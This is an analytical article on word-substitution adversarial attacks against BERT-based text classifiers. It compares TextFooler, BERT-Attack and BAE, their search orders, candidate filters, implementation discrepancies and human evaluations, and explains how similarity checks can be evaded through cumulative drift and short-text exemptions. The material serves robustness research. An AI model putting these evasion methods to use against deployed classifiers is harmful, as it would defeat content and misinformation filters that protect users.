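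Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, point out that changing the three top-ranked words may fail when changing only the first and third would succeed. Their search keeps the best combination so far and tries adding each remaining word to it, instead of taking the next word on the list. They compared this search with PWWS, using WordNet candidates for both and allowing at most 20 changes. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, their search raised the success rate from 90.6% to 95.6% and reduced the average number of changed words from 5.9 to 4.5. They didn't test the search on BERT.

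A full greedy search tries every candidate at every position before each change. For a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, an attack with a fixed ranking needs at most 1,020 queries. A full greedy search needs 1,000 for the first change alone, and up to 10,500 if it changes every word. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for a full greedy search, but only in proportion to the length for a ranked attack.

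On short texts, full greedy search can be worth the extra queries. Yoo and colleagues found that against BERT on MR, with HowNet candidates, it succeeded on 78.6% of texts using 214 queries, while ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% using 59. One likely reason for the gap is that their constraints compared each new version with the original text. Every change used up some of the permitted difference, so a ranked attack could reach the limit by changing words that had little effect.

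Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several partly altered texts at once. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combined it with a TextFooler-style ranking. Increasing the number of texts kept from one to ten raised the success rate against BERT on MR from 89.0% to 92.6%, but also raised the query count from 101 to 516. The share of words changed fell slightly, from 15.5% to 15.1%.

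When Zhu and colleagues replaced word-vector neighbours with BERT's predictions, the success rate rose from 89.0% to 93.6% and the share of words changed fell from 15.3% to 13.1%, while the query count stayed at 101. On these figures, an attacker would gain more from better candidates than from a wider search.

Later attacks have tried to correct the ranking. The attack in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) scores the positions again in the altered text. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, estimate importance with LIME, a method that alters many words in different combinations and fits a simple model to the victim model's outputs. LIME can therefore detect a word's effect when other words are missing. It gave better results than masking one word at a time on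 two of their five tasks, but needed many more queries. Their attack can also skip a highly ranked word if none of its replacements helps.

### Why order affects the quality of the text

A better order lets the attack succeed with fewer changes, which matters because each replacement can introduce a wrong sense, a grammatical error or an odd phrase. The table shows results from Yoo and colleagues for BERT on Yelp, again with HowNet candidates. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so a large increase suggests less natural writing.

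| Search order | Success rate | Queries | Words changed | USE similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 0.945 | 22.8% |
| PWWS ranking | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 0.940 | 28.1% |
| Ranking by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 0.919 | 46.4% |
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 0.898 | 74.6% |

The last three columns cover only texts that every search method attacked successfully, so a method doesn't score worse for also succeeding on harder texts. All four searches used the same HowNet lists and constraints, but the random order raised perplexity more than three times as much as the full greedy search did. Two attacks can therefore differ in fluency because of their search order, even if neither has better candidate words.

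Success rates and query counts can hide this damage. Berger and colleagues also tried an attack that chose both the positions and the replacements at random, going over the text repeatedly until the label changed. Without constraints, it succeeded on 98.7% of MR texts with only 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words.

Even an attack with a low perturbation rate can change a text's meaning. The words that matter most to a classifier are often the ones that matter most to a reader, so a ranked attack makes fewer changes, but in places where they are more likely to alter the meaning. In one of Li and colleagues' MultiNLI examples, the premise is "Some rooms have balconies" and the hypothesis is that all of them do. BERT-Attack changed only "Some" to "Many", and the classifier's answer went from contradiction to neutral. The replaced word specifies how many rooms have balconies, which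 is what the hypothesis is about.

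## How does TextFooler choose replacements, and where does the sentence come in?

TextFooler ranks a text's words by importance, then works down the list, building a set of candidate replacements for one word at a time. In an SNLI example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach". The correct label is neutral, since a child can hold a beach ball anywhere. TextFooler changed the hypothesis to "The youngster is at the shore", and BERT then labelled it as following from the premise.

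### One word through the pipeline

Suppose the attack has already changed "child" to "youngster" and now reaches "beach". Apart from "shore", the candidates below are invented.

1. **Neighbours.** The attack finds the 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to that of "beach" and drops any whose cosine is below a threshold. This might leave "shore", "coast", "seaside", "sandy" and "volleyball".
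2. **Part of speech.** A tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, checks each candidate. "Sandy" is an adjective, so the attack drops it.
3. **Sentence similarity.** The attack puts each remaining word into the text, and USE scores the new version against the old one. "Volleyball" scores too low and drops out.
4. **Choice.** The attack submits the surviving versions to the victim. "Shore" and "coast" both flip the label, but "seaside" does not. "Coast" may produce the more confident error, but the attack chooses "shore" if its USE score is higher.

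If no candidate had flipped the label, the attack would have kept the one that most lowered the score for "neutral", if any did, and moved on to the next word. TextFooler therefore chooses only the last replacement for its closeness to the original. It chooses the earlier ones, from the candidates that pass the filters, for how much they lower the victim's score for the original label.

A word's neighbour list is the same in every sentence, so the cosines between word pairs can be computed before any attack begins. The code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *TextFooler* page, include this as an optional step. The sentence first affects the choice of replacements in the part-of-speech and similarity checks, which can remove "volleyball" but can't add "seafront" if it is not among the 50 neighbours.

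The final choice also depends on the sentence, because the classifier under attack scores the whole text. But this step favours words that mislead the classifier, whether or not they fit the sentence.

### The paper and the code

Researchers usually run a version of TextFooler that differs in several ways from the one in the paper. The table compares the paper's version with the one in the TextAttack library.

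| Setting | Paper | TextAttack's version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cosine between old and new word | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Part of speech | Must match | Must match, but nouns and verbs may replace each other |
| Measure of sentence similarity | Cosine between the two vectors | Angle between the two vectors |
| Text that USE encodes | The sentence | 15 words around the change |
| Text used for comparison | The original in the prose, the current version in the pseudocode | The current version |
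| Short texts | No exemption mentioned | Texts under 15 words pass automatically |

The library's developers trace two of these differences to the code that Jin and colleagues released. One is the word threshold, which they found to be 0.5 by reading that code and running tests. A cosine threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between two word vectors, while 0.7 allows only about 46 degrees. The published results therefore probably come from a looser attack than the paper describes.

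The other is a slip in the similarity formula. Let θ be the angle between the two sentence vectors, in radians. Angular similarity is normally 1 − θ/π, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they point in opposite directions. The released code left out the division by π and accepted a replacement if

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, which means θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees

On the normal scale, this is a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.878. Omitting the division by π made the filter much stricter than its nominal setting. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees and probably rejected very little.

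### How much of the text the filters use

The part-of-speech check uses only a few nearby words. In TextAttack's version, the tagger labels the old word and then the new one, using up to four words before it and three after it. This context can help the tagger recognize "book" as a noun in "read the book" and a verb in "book the hotel". It can also mislead the tagger into labeling an unsuitable word according to its position.

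The similarity check covers more text, but often not all of it. TextAttack takes the changed word and the seven words on either side, or the first or last 15 words of the text if the change is near the edge. That is about 7% of an average 215-word IMDB review. A single replacement affects the encoding of 15 words more than that of 215, so the window probably makes the check stricter for long reviews. But the score can't reflect a contradiction between the new word and text outside the window.

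If a text has fewer than 15 words, TextAttack gives every replacement a similarity score of 1, so every replacement passes the similarity check. MR sentences average 20 words, and many have fewer than 15.

For entailment pairs, the library joins the premise and hypothesis before counting words. The pair about the beach ball has 18 words in total, so the check applies. When "beach" changes at the end of the hypothesis, the window covers the last 15 words of the joined text, nine of which come from the premise. The attack never edits the premise, so these nine words are the same in both versions and probably raise the similarity score.

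### Small changes that add up

Jin and colleagues write that each new version is compared with the original text, but their pseudocode compares it with the current version, which already contains the earlier replacements, as does TextAttack's implementation. A text can therefore move away from the original through a series of changes that are each small enough to pass the comparison.

One replacement can turn the sentence vector by up to 0.5 radians. Two could turn it by up to 1 radian, which lowers its cosine with the original sentence's vector to 0.54, and three by up to 1.5 radians, which lowers the cosine to 0.07. These are worst cases, because real replacements are unlikely to all push the vector in the same direction.

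Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, measured how much this matters. They attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from AG's News and 1,000 Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. The table shows TextFooler's success rate under three versions of the similarity check.

| Similarity check | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Against the previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
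| Against the original text | 24.95% | 49.22% |

As implemented, the check lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points on AG's News and one on Yelp. With nearly the same threshold, but always comparing against the original, it lowered the rate by 64 and 42 points. Most of TextFooler's success on AG's News, and nearly half of it on Yelp, depended on moving further from the original than the threshold appears to allow.

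### The original results on BERT

When Jin and colleagues released TextFooler in 2019, BERT was new and hardly anyone had tested it against attacks on text classification. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with the following results. The MultiNLI row uses the "matched" development set, whose texts come from the same genres as the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | USE similarity |
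|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 |
| MultiNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0.57 |

Older networks did even worse. On IMDB, the attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5% of the words. BERT needed more changes, about 13 words in a review of average length. The fake-news classifier was the most resistant. Jin and colleagues report that it was easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

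The similarity column supports the finding about drift. The SNLI average of 0.45 is below the filter's threshold, whether the threshold is expressed as a cosine (0.878) or in the released code's units (0.5). Many altered pairs must therefore have ended up further from the original than the filter would allow in a single replacement. Drift could explain this, and so could an exemption for short texts, since SNLI hypotheses average only eight words.

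Across the datasets and victim models, the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity for classification and 97% for entailment. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that both measures are useful. It also suggests that a high average similarity mainly means the attack changed few words, and is only weak evidence that the replacements were good.

### Removing the sentence filter

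To test the similarity check, Jin and colleagues ran the attack again without it. On MR, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the success rate rose from about 87% to 93%. The attack also changed fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and made fewer queries (131 instead of 166), but average similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.58.

Lower similarity despite fewer changes suggests that the replacements themselves were worse without the filter. But the filter also leads TextFooler to change more words. When the filter rejects the most damaging neighbour of an important word, TextFooler has to use a weaker neighbour or move down the list and change another word as well.

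The pattern was similar on longer reviews, with IMDB similarity falling from 0.86 to 0.82 without the filter. On SNLI the filter made almost no difference, as removing it changed after-attack accuracy from 4.0% to 3.6% and similarity from 0.45 to 0.44. Jin and colleagues attribute this to USE, which they found less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of fewer than about 20 words.

These similarity figures are also somewhat circular, because the filter and the measurement of its benefit use the same encoder. Rejecting texts with low USE scores will tend to raise the average score, even if human readers see no improvement. Jin and colleagues did not ask people to rate the texts produced without the filter.

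One of the paper's two pairs of examples uses the MR fragment "like a south of the border melrose place". With the filter, the attack changed "place" to "spot". Without it, the attack chose "mise", perhaps through the cooking term "mise en place". "Spot" is the better synonym, but *Melrose Place* is a television series, so any replacement loses the reference.

In the other example, "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the unfiltered attack replaced the adjective "expressive" with the noun "diction", which the part-of-speech check should have prevented. The tagger may have labelled "diction" an adjective because it follows "very". With the filter, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", which is closer, but it also changed "faces" to "face", producing "their computer animated face are very affective".

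Both fragments have fewer than 15 words, so TextAttack's version would not have applied the similarity check to either. Jin and colleagues may have used different settings, or removing the filter may also have changed the final step, where the attack uses similarity to choose between candidates that flip the label.

### What human readers thought

Jin and colleagues had 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI rated by people, using two university-educated native English speakers for each rating task. On a grammar scale from 1 to 5, the altered MR sentences averaged 4.01 and the originals 4.22. On SNLI, the averages were 4.27 and 4.50. The drop was small, but a minority of sentences could be badly damaged without lowering the average much.

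People gave the altered texts the same labels as the originals in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Some disagreement would probably arise even on unchanged texts, because people don't always label the same sentence the same way. Still, if up to 15% of the altered SNLI pairs deserved a new label, some of BERT's apparent errors on SNLI were correct answers.

The raters judged whether each altered text was similar in meaning to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the texts were rated dissimilar and the rest similar, or that 18% were rated ambiguous and none dissimilar.

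The rated MR texts came from an attack on an LSTM, an older type of network, so their ratings are weak evidence about the attack on BERT. The LSTM attack changed 14.9% of the words, compared with 16.7% for BERT. Only the rated SNLI texts came from an attack on BERT.

The wording of the question may also have raised the similarity scores. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They instead asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Texts from TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 3.28 across IMDB, Yelp and MR, and 3.37 on MR alone. They suggest requiring at least 4, which they reached only with a much stricter version of the attack.

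The two sets of ratings also involve different victim models and raters, so we can't be certain that the wording explains the whole gap. But Morris and colleagues' question comes closer to measuring semantic preservation, because asking whether two sentences are "similar" is a weak test when five out of six words are unchanged.

Jin and colleagues cite "the big metaphorical wave" as an example of TextFooler's fluent output, but even this example is doubtful. In their table, the supposed original contains the odd phrases "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares", while the altered version has "core" and "fears". The two lines are almost certainly swapped. If so, the reviewer wrote "the big metaphorical wave", and TextFooler produced "the overwhelming metaphorical wave", along with "knot" and "scares".

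### What the filters miss

In the original online version of their paper, Jin and colleagues identify three kinds of error: wrong word senses, bad grammar and changes that matter for a particular task. Each can be traced to something the filters do not measure.

TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". The two verbs are plausible neighbours in the vector space because evidence can "show" or "testify to" a fact, but nobody can testify money to someone. The part-of-speech check passes the change because both words are verbs. It also misses the agreement error ("one man" needs "testifies") because TextAttack's tagger uses broad categories that don't separate singular from plural or one verb form from another. This also explains how an SNLI hypothesis could end up as "The boys are in band garment".

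Changing "biking" to "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking" produces another kind of grammatical error. Jin and colleagues attribute it to the fact that "biking" can be a noun or a verb. But the rule that lets nouns and verbs replace each other would allow this change even if the tagger correctly identified "biking" as a verb. Requiring the same part of speech would have prevented the error, but it would have left fewer candidates for words that can be either.

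Changing "kid" to "girl" in an entailment pair is harder to prevent. Both words are nouns with close meanings, and "a girl is running" is grammatical. TextFooler uses the same checks for film reviews and entailment, and none of them tests whether the new hypothesis still follows from the premise.

Sentiment tasks have the same problem when a replacement changes the reviewer's opinion. Morris and colleagues list ten randomly chosen attempts against BERT on MR, nine of them successful. In one, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. "Just" can mean "barely", as "hardly" does, but here it weakens the criticism. In another, a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" became "pompous enough", and the label went from positive to negative. Most readers would probably agree with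 BERT's new label, but it still counts as an error in the attack's success rate.

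## How does BERT-Attack draw replacements from the unmasked sentence?

BERT-Attack takes its candidates from BERT's predictions for the unmasked sentence, whereas TextFooler's filters can only reject neighbours that don't suit the sentence. In one IMDB review that Li and colleagues attacked, the writer complains that a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey* changed facts "to make the story more 'horrible?'". BERT-Attack replaced "story" with "plot", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

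The candidates for a word are the K tokens to which BERT assigns the highest probability at that word's position, minus any that the filters remove. K was 48 for every dataset, according to notes from the attack's author in TextAttack's recipe.

### Leaving the word visible

BERT can make predictions for a visible word because, during training, some of the words it had to predict were left unchanged and others were replaced with random words. BERT therefore learned to give a visible word a high probability while leaving some probability for other words that fit the context.

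BERT's most probable prediction is usually the original word, which the attack skips. The attack uses the next most probable words as candidates, and these tend to be related to the original word as well as to its surroundings.

Li and colleagues leave the word visible, following research on lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a sentence. They give two reasons. Hiding the word can lose its meaning, as in the "I like the cat" example, where "dog" is an equally good guess once "cat" is hidden. It would also take more computation, because BERT would have to run separately for each word under attack.

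Leaving a word visible makes related words more probable, but it doesn't rule out unrelated words or opposites. A list of 48 candidates for "cat" may well still include "dog", though lower down. Li and colleagues found that increasing K raised the success rate, while the average USE similarity fell by less than 2%. They conclude that the candidates are all reasonable, which is generous, since one bad word in a long review hardly affects the whole text's similarity score.

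Li and colleagues also tried dropping candidates that BERT rated improbable. On IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries from 454 to 440, but after-attack accuracy rose from 11.4% to 12.4%, meaning the attack failed on about ten more texts in 1,000. They suspect that some of the improbable words are not meaningful replacements, so a higher success rate may partly reflect worse substitutions.

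### One run of BERT for the whole text

Because BERT-Attack doesn't mask any words, it needs to run BERT only once to get predictions for every position. For a text of n tokens, this gives a table with n rows of K candidates. The attack then goes through the words from most to least important and looks up the row for each.

The disadvantage is that the table still describes the original text after the attack has changed some of it. Suppose the attack first changes "coffee" to "beer" in the sentence "He drinks strong coffee every morning". The candidates for "strong" still come from the sentence about coffee, so they may include "hot" and "black" but not "cold". Two replacements that each fit the original sentence may therefore not fit together.

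TextAttack's version instead runs BERT on the current text, with all earlier replacements in place, whenever it needs new candidates. The library can store candidate lists for reuse, but its core code indexes them by the current text, so a stored list no longer applies once any word changes. OpenAttack, another library of attacks on text classifiers, follows the paper and runs BERT once on the original text. Li (2020) does the same in *bert_pair_robust.py*, a script that attacks pairs of texts. The script carries Li's name but comes from another project's repository, so other people may have changed its settings.

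Updating the candidates also has a drawback. A faster version of the genetic attack computes all candidates from the original text instead. The reason, quoted in TextAttack's recipe for that attack, is that the meaning drifts when an attack computes candidates from the altered text and can replace the same word several times. TextAttack's BERT-Attack prevents repeated replacement of the same word by changing each word at most once. But if "beer" has replaced "coffee", the next candidates will suit a sentence about beer, and the text may move further from its original meaning.

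For pairs of texts, the implementations also differ in what they give BERT. Li's script gives it only the text under attack, so the candidates for a hypothesis would be the same whatever the premise was. TextAttack gives it both texts. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and OpenAttack leaves any word beyond that point unchanged, which would exclude much of an 885-word news article from the attack.

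### Words that BERT splits into pieces

BERT splits many rarer words into pieces because its vocabulary has no single token for them. "Unwatchable", for example, might become "un", "watch" and "able". BERT then predicts a replacement for each piece, and the attack has to combine these replacements into words.

For a word with t pieces, the paper's method is as follows:

1. Take the top K predictions for each piece.
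2. List every combination, of which there are K to the power of t.
3. Join the pieces of each combination into a word.
4. Rank the combinations by perplexity under BERT and keep the best K.

With 48 candidates, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. If BERT gives the pieces of a combination the probabilities p₁ to p_t, its perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ)

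A lower perplexity means a more probable combination. Two pieces with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 have a perplexity of 5, while two with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 10, so the first pair would rank higher.

A low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the result is a real word or has the right meaning. Each combination also has as many pieces as the original word, so the method could turn "unwatchable" into another word made of three pieces, but it would never produce "dull" if that is a single token.

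The full search takes a lot of computation, and the available implementations handle this differently. OpenAttack and Li's script keep only four predictions per piece and score only the first 24 combinations. A three-piece word has 64 combinations, and the first 24 include only two of the four predictions for the first piece. Both programs score each combination without the surrounding sentence, so the sentence affects which pieces are available but not which combination ranks highest.

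TextAttack builds all the combinations, but a 2024 copy of its code sorts them by perplexity and then fails to store the sorted list. It therefore keeps the first 48 combinations in their unsorted order, in which the last piece changes fastest. For a three-piece word, most of these candidates have the same first two pieces, usually those of the original word. "Unwatchable" would produce variants such as "unwatched", whatever their perplexity.

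TextAttack's recipe includes a warning that the attack is "super slow". Newer TextAttack documentation lowers the default from 48 candidates to 8 to keep the running time manageable. This reduces the combinations for a three-piece word to 512, but also leaves far fewer options for ordinary words.

Li and colleagues tested the sub-word procedure by running the attack without it, skipping every word that BERT splits. On Yelp, after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1%, and average similarity fell from 0.77 to 0.74. On MultiNLI premises, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 14.7%, similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.63, and the share of words changed rose from 7.9% to 9.3%. Rare words are often specific and informative, so an attack that can't replace them has to change more of the other words.

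The procedure added little to BERT-Attack's running time, which rose from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds per IMDB review. TextFooler took 42.4 seconds and the genetic attack took 2,582. Li and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as three times faster than TextFooler, which is true of the version that skips split words, but the full version was about 2.7 times faster. An extra 1.8 seconds per review seems too short for scoring 110,592 combinations at a time, so the published experiments probably used a shortcut like the one in Li's script.

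### What the filters remove

The paper describes two filters on individual words. One removes candidates that appear in a list of stop words from NLTK, a Python library for language processing. The list in Li's script includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting one of them. It also includes "all" and "most" but not "some" or "many", so a list like this would allow the change from "Some" to "Many" in the MultiNLI premise about balconies.

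The other filter removes antonyms, and Li and colleagues apply it only to sentiment tasks. They need it because BERT may predict "bad" as a replacement for "good". They write that the filter uses synonym dictionaries, and they cite the work on counter-fitted vectors.

In Li's script, the filter rejects a candidate if it and the original word both have counter-fitted vectors and the cosine between them is below 0.7. This excludes much more than antonyms. Counter-fitting aims for a cosine of 0 or less between antonyms, so a threshold just above 0 would remove most known opposites. At 0.7, a candidate has to be a close neighbour of the original word, as in the published description of TextFooler. The sentiment results may therefore come from words that BERT predicts and that are also close to the original in the counter-fitted vectors, although the paper's experiments may have used a lower threshold.

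The sentence-similarity filter matters less in BERT-Attack than in TextFooler. According to the author's notes in TextAttack's recipe, Li and colleagues ran the attack first and then discarded altered texts with low USE scores. They set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets such as IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets such as MultiNLI. A cosine of 0.2 allows an angle of 78 degrees, so the filter can't have removed much from the entailment results. Because the filter runs only at the end, the attack also can't try a different word when the altered text is too far from the original.

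The table compares the paper's settings, as supplemented by the author's notes, with those of the two libraries.

| Setting | Paper and author's notes | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that BERT reads | Original | Current version | Original |
| Candidates per word (K) | 48 | 48, later 8 | 36 |
| Combinations for a three-piece word | 110,592 | 110,592, later 512 | 24 |
| Antonym filter | Sentiment tasks only | None | Off by default |
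| Maximum share of words changed | 40% for most datasets | 40% | About 20% |
| USE threshold | 0 to 0.7, applied afterwards | 0.2, applied during the search | None |

The missing antonym filter probably matters most. On film reviews, either library's default version can replace "good" with "bad" and count the changed label as a success. Published results for "BERT-Attack" may therefore come from attacks that differ considerably from the one in the paper.

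### The original comparison with TextFooler

In 2020, Li and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers on 1,000 test texts per dataset and compared the results with TextFooler's. Each cell below gives BERT-Attack's figure first and TextFooler's second.

| Text under attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
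| IMDB | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG's News | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| Fake news | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 |
| SNLI hypothesis | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 |
| SNLI premise | 16.1% / 20.8% | 9.3% / 33.4% | 30 / 142 |
| MultiNLI hypothesis | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 |
| MultiNLI premise | 11.9% / 25.3% | 7.9% / 26.5% | 44 / 152 |

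(The TextFooler figures for Yelp differ slightly from those in the TextFooler paper, which gives 13.9% of words changed.)

On reviews, BERT-Attack fooled the classifier slightly more often than TextFooler did, with about 15 more texts in 1,000 on Yelp and 22 more on IMDB. Some of that difference could be due to chance. BERT-Attack also replaced far fewer words. In a Yelp review of average length, it replaced about six words and TextFooler about 20. In a fake-news article, the figures were about 10 and 104.

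BERT-Attack also needed less than half as many queries on both review datasets. Later work, such as *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), also tries to reduce the number of queries in the same soft-label setting.

These results don't isolate the effect of BERT's candidates, because the two attacks also had different constraints. TextFooler checked parts of speech and sentence similarity before accepting each word, while BERT-Attack filtered its finished texts with a looser similarity threshold. This difference probably explains only part of the gap in how many words the attacks changed. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, it changed only slightly fewer words on MR.

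BERT-Attack's advantage is less clear in the similarity scores. Both attacks scored 0.86 on IMDB, while on Yelp BERT-Attack scored 0.77 and TextFooler 0.74. BERT-Attack changed fewer words, which by itself tends to raise the score, so its individual replacements may have moved the text further from its original meaning than TextFooler's did.

TextFooler did better than BERT-Attack on SNLI hypotheses, reducing accuracy to 4.0% rather than 7.4%. Its altered hypotheses also had a higher similarity score, 0.45 compared with 0.40, although it changed more words. The hypotheses average eight words, and Li and colleagues believe that replacements from context are less reasonable in very short texts. In "The child is at the beach", for example, the other words give BERT little information about which nouns would suit the situation. The original word gives BERT some guidance, but a synonym list is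 also based on that word.

For this reason, Li and colleagues preferred to attack premises, which are longer. On premises, BERT-Attack did better on both datasets, and TextFooler changed between a quarter and a third of the words. They also suggest combining BERT-Attack with synonym replacement for short texts, but didn't test the combination.

BERT supplied the candidates and was also the starting point for the victims, but tests on other models suggest that the attack didn't depend on this similarity. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 10.2% by changing 2.7% of the words, fewer than it needed against BERT. A larger version of BERT fell from 98.2% to 12.4%. The most resistant model was ESIM, an entailment classifier that encodes the two texts separately. The attack reduced its accuracy on MultiNLI from 76.2% to 9.6%, but had to change 21.7% of the words.

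### How people rated the altered texts

Li and colleagues gave three annotators a shuffled mix of 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The annotators labeled the texts and rated grammar and meaning on scales. Li and colleagues then used the majority label and averaged the ratings.

| Texts | Correct label | Meaning score | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
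| IMDB, altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MultiNLI, original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MultiNLI, altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The IMDB results are fairly good. With 100 texts in each group, the fall from 0.91 to 0.85 could be due to chance, and the grammar score fell by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But the attack changed only about nine of the 215 words in an average review, so the annotators read mostly original text.

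On MultiNLI, the share of correct labels fell by 20 points, a drop that chance does not easily explain. Li and colleagues point out that people wrote the hypotheses from the premises, so the two share many words, and changing a shared word makes the pair harder to judge. This may be true, but it also means that the original label was no longer clearly correct for many altered pairs. They nevertheless state that the changes in the paper's printed examples do not mislead human judges, and one of those examples changes "Some" to "Many".

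The original texts scored 3.9 and 4.1 for meaning, although a text compared with itself should get the highest possible score. The annotators therefore seem to have rated how much sense each text made, not whether it kept the meaning of the original. If so, the scores provide little evidence about whether the attack preserves meaning.

The annotators also saw no texts from TextFooler, so the study can't show whether BERT's candidates read better than the vector-space neighbours TextFooler uses. Comparing the scores with those in the TextFooler paper wouldn't show this either, because that study used different datasets and raters.

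Changes in the correct label may also help explain another result. Li and colleagues took texts that fooled one classifier and tested them on others. MultiNLI premises altered to fool the standard BERT reduced the larger BERT's accuracy to 43%, from 86.4% on unaltered texts. IMDB reviews altered in the same way reduced it only to 86%, from 98.2%. If an altered pair really deserves a new label, any competent classifier will tend to "fail" on it. The two models may also share weaknesses, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. (Training on altered texts made the victim harder to attack, but that doesn't separate them either.)

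In their conclusion, Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's candidates can be antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it, and suggest that language models that generate more closely related words might help. One of their examples shows a less obvious problem. BERT-Attack changed "I highly recommend it" at the end of a favourable IMDB review to "I inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. The new sentence is grammatical and still a recommendation, but "inordinately" means "excessively", which implies a criticism the reviewer never made, and few people would write the phrase.

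## How does BAE draw replacements by masking a word, and what does inserting words add?

BAE hides a word before BERT predicts its replacement, whereas BERT-Attack leaves the word visible. Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a restaurant review that reads "Our server was great and we had perfect service". BAE-R, the basic version of the attack, changed it to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", which switched a BERT classifier's label from positive to negative. Three other versions of BAE can also insert new words.

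### Predicting a hidden word

BAE-R starts with the words whose deletion most lowers the score for the correct label. At each position it puts a blank marker in place of the word. If the text currently reads s₁ to sₙ, the candidates for position i are the 50 tokens t with the highest probability

P(t | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, ___, sᵢ₊₁ … sₙ)

This formula doesn't include the word at position i, so that word doesn't influence BERT's predictions. BAE-R then filters the candidates and chooses among the rest as TextFooler does. Garg and Ramakrishnan followed Shi and Huang, who had used BERT's predictions similarly to test classifiers that judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

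This is why, when "good" is masked in "The food was good", BERT may predict "bad" as readily as "great". *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example from a film review. The reviewer writes that "passion, melodrama, sorrow, laugther, and tears" cascade over the screen. BAE changed the list to "passion, shame, humor, laugther, and greed". The new words fit the list, but "humor" is close to the opposite of "sorrow", and "greed" has nothing to do with "tears".

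Leaving the word visible gives BERT more information. Chiang and Lee again collected both kinds of candidates for "Sets" in the headline about a launch date for human spaceflight. When the word was visible, BERT's candidates included "establishes", "determines" and "announces". When it was hidden, they included "announced", but also "google", "first" and "larsen".

Masking makes rare words easier to replace. TextAttack's version of BAE replaces the whole word with one blank marker, however many pieces the word has, so "unwatchable" could become "dull". BERT-Attack's piece-by-piece method can't make that substitution.

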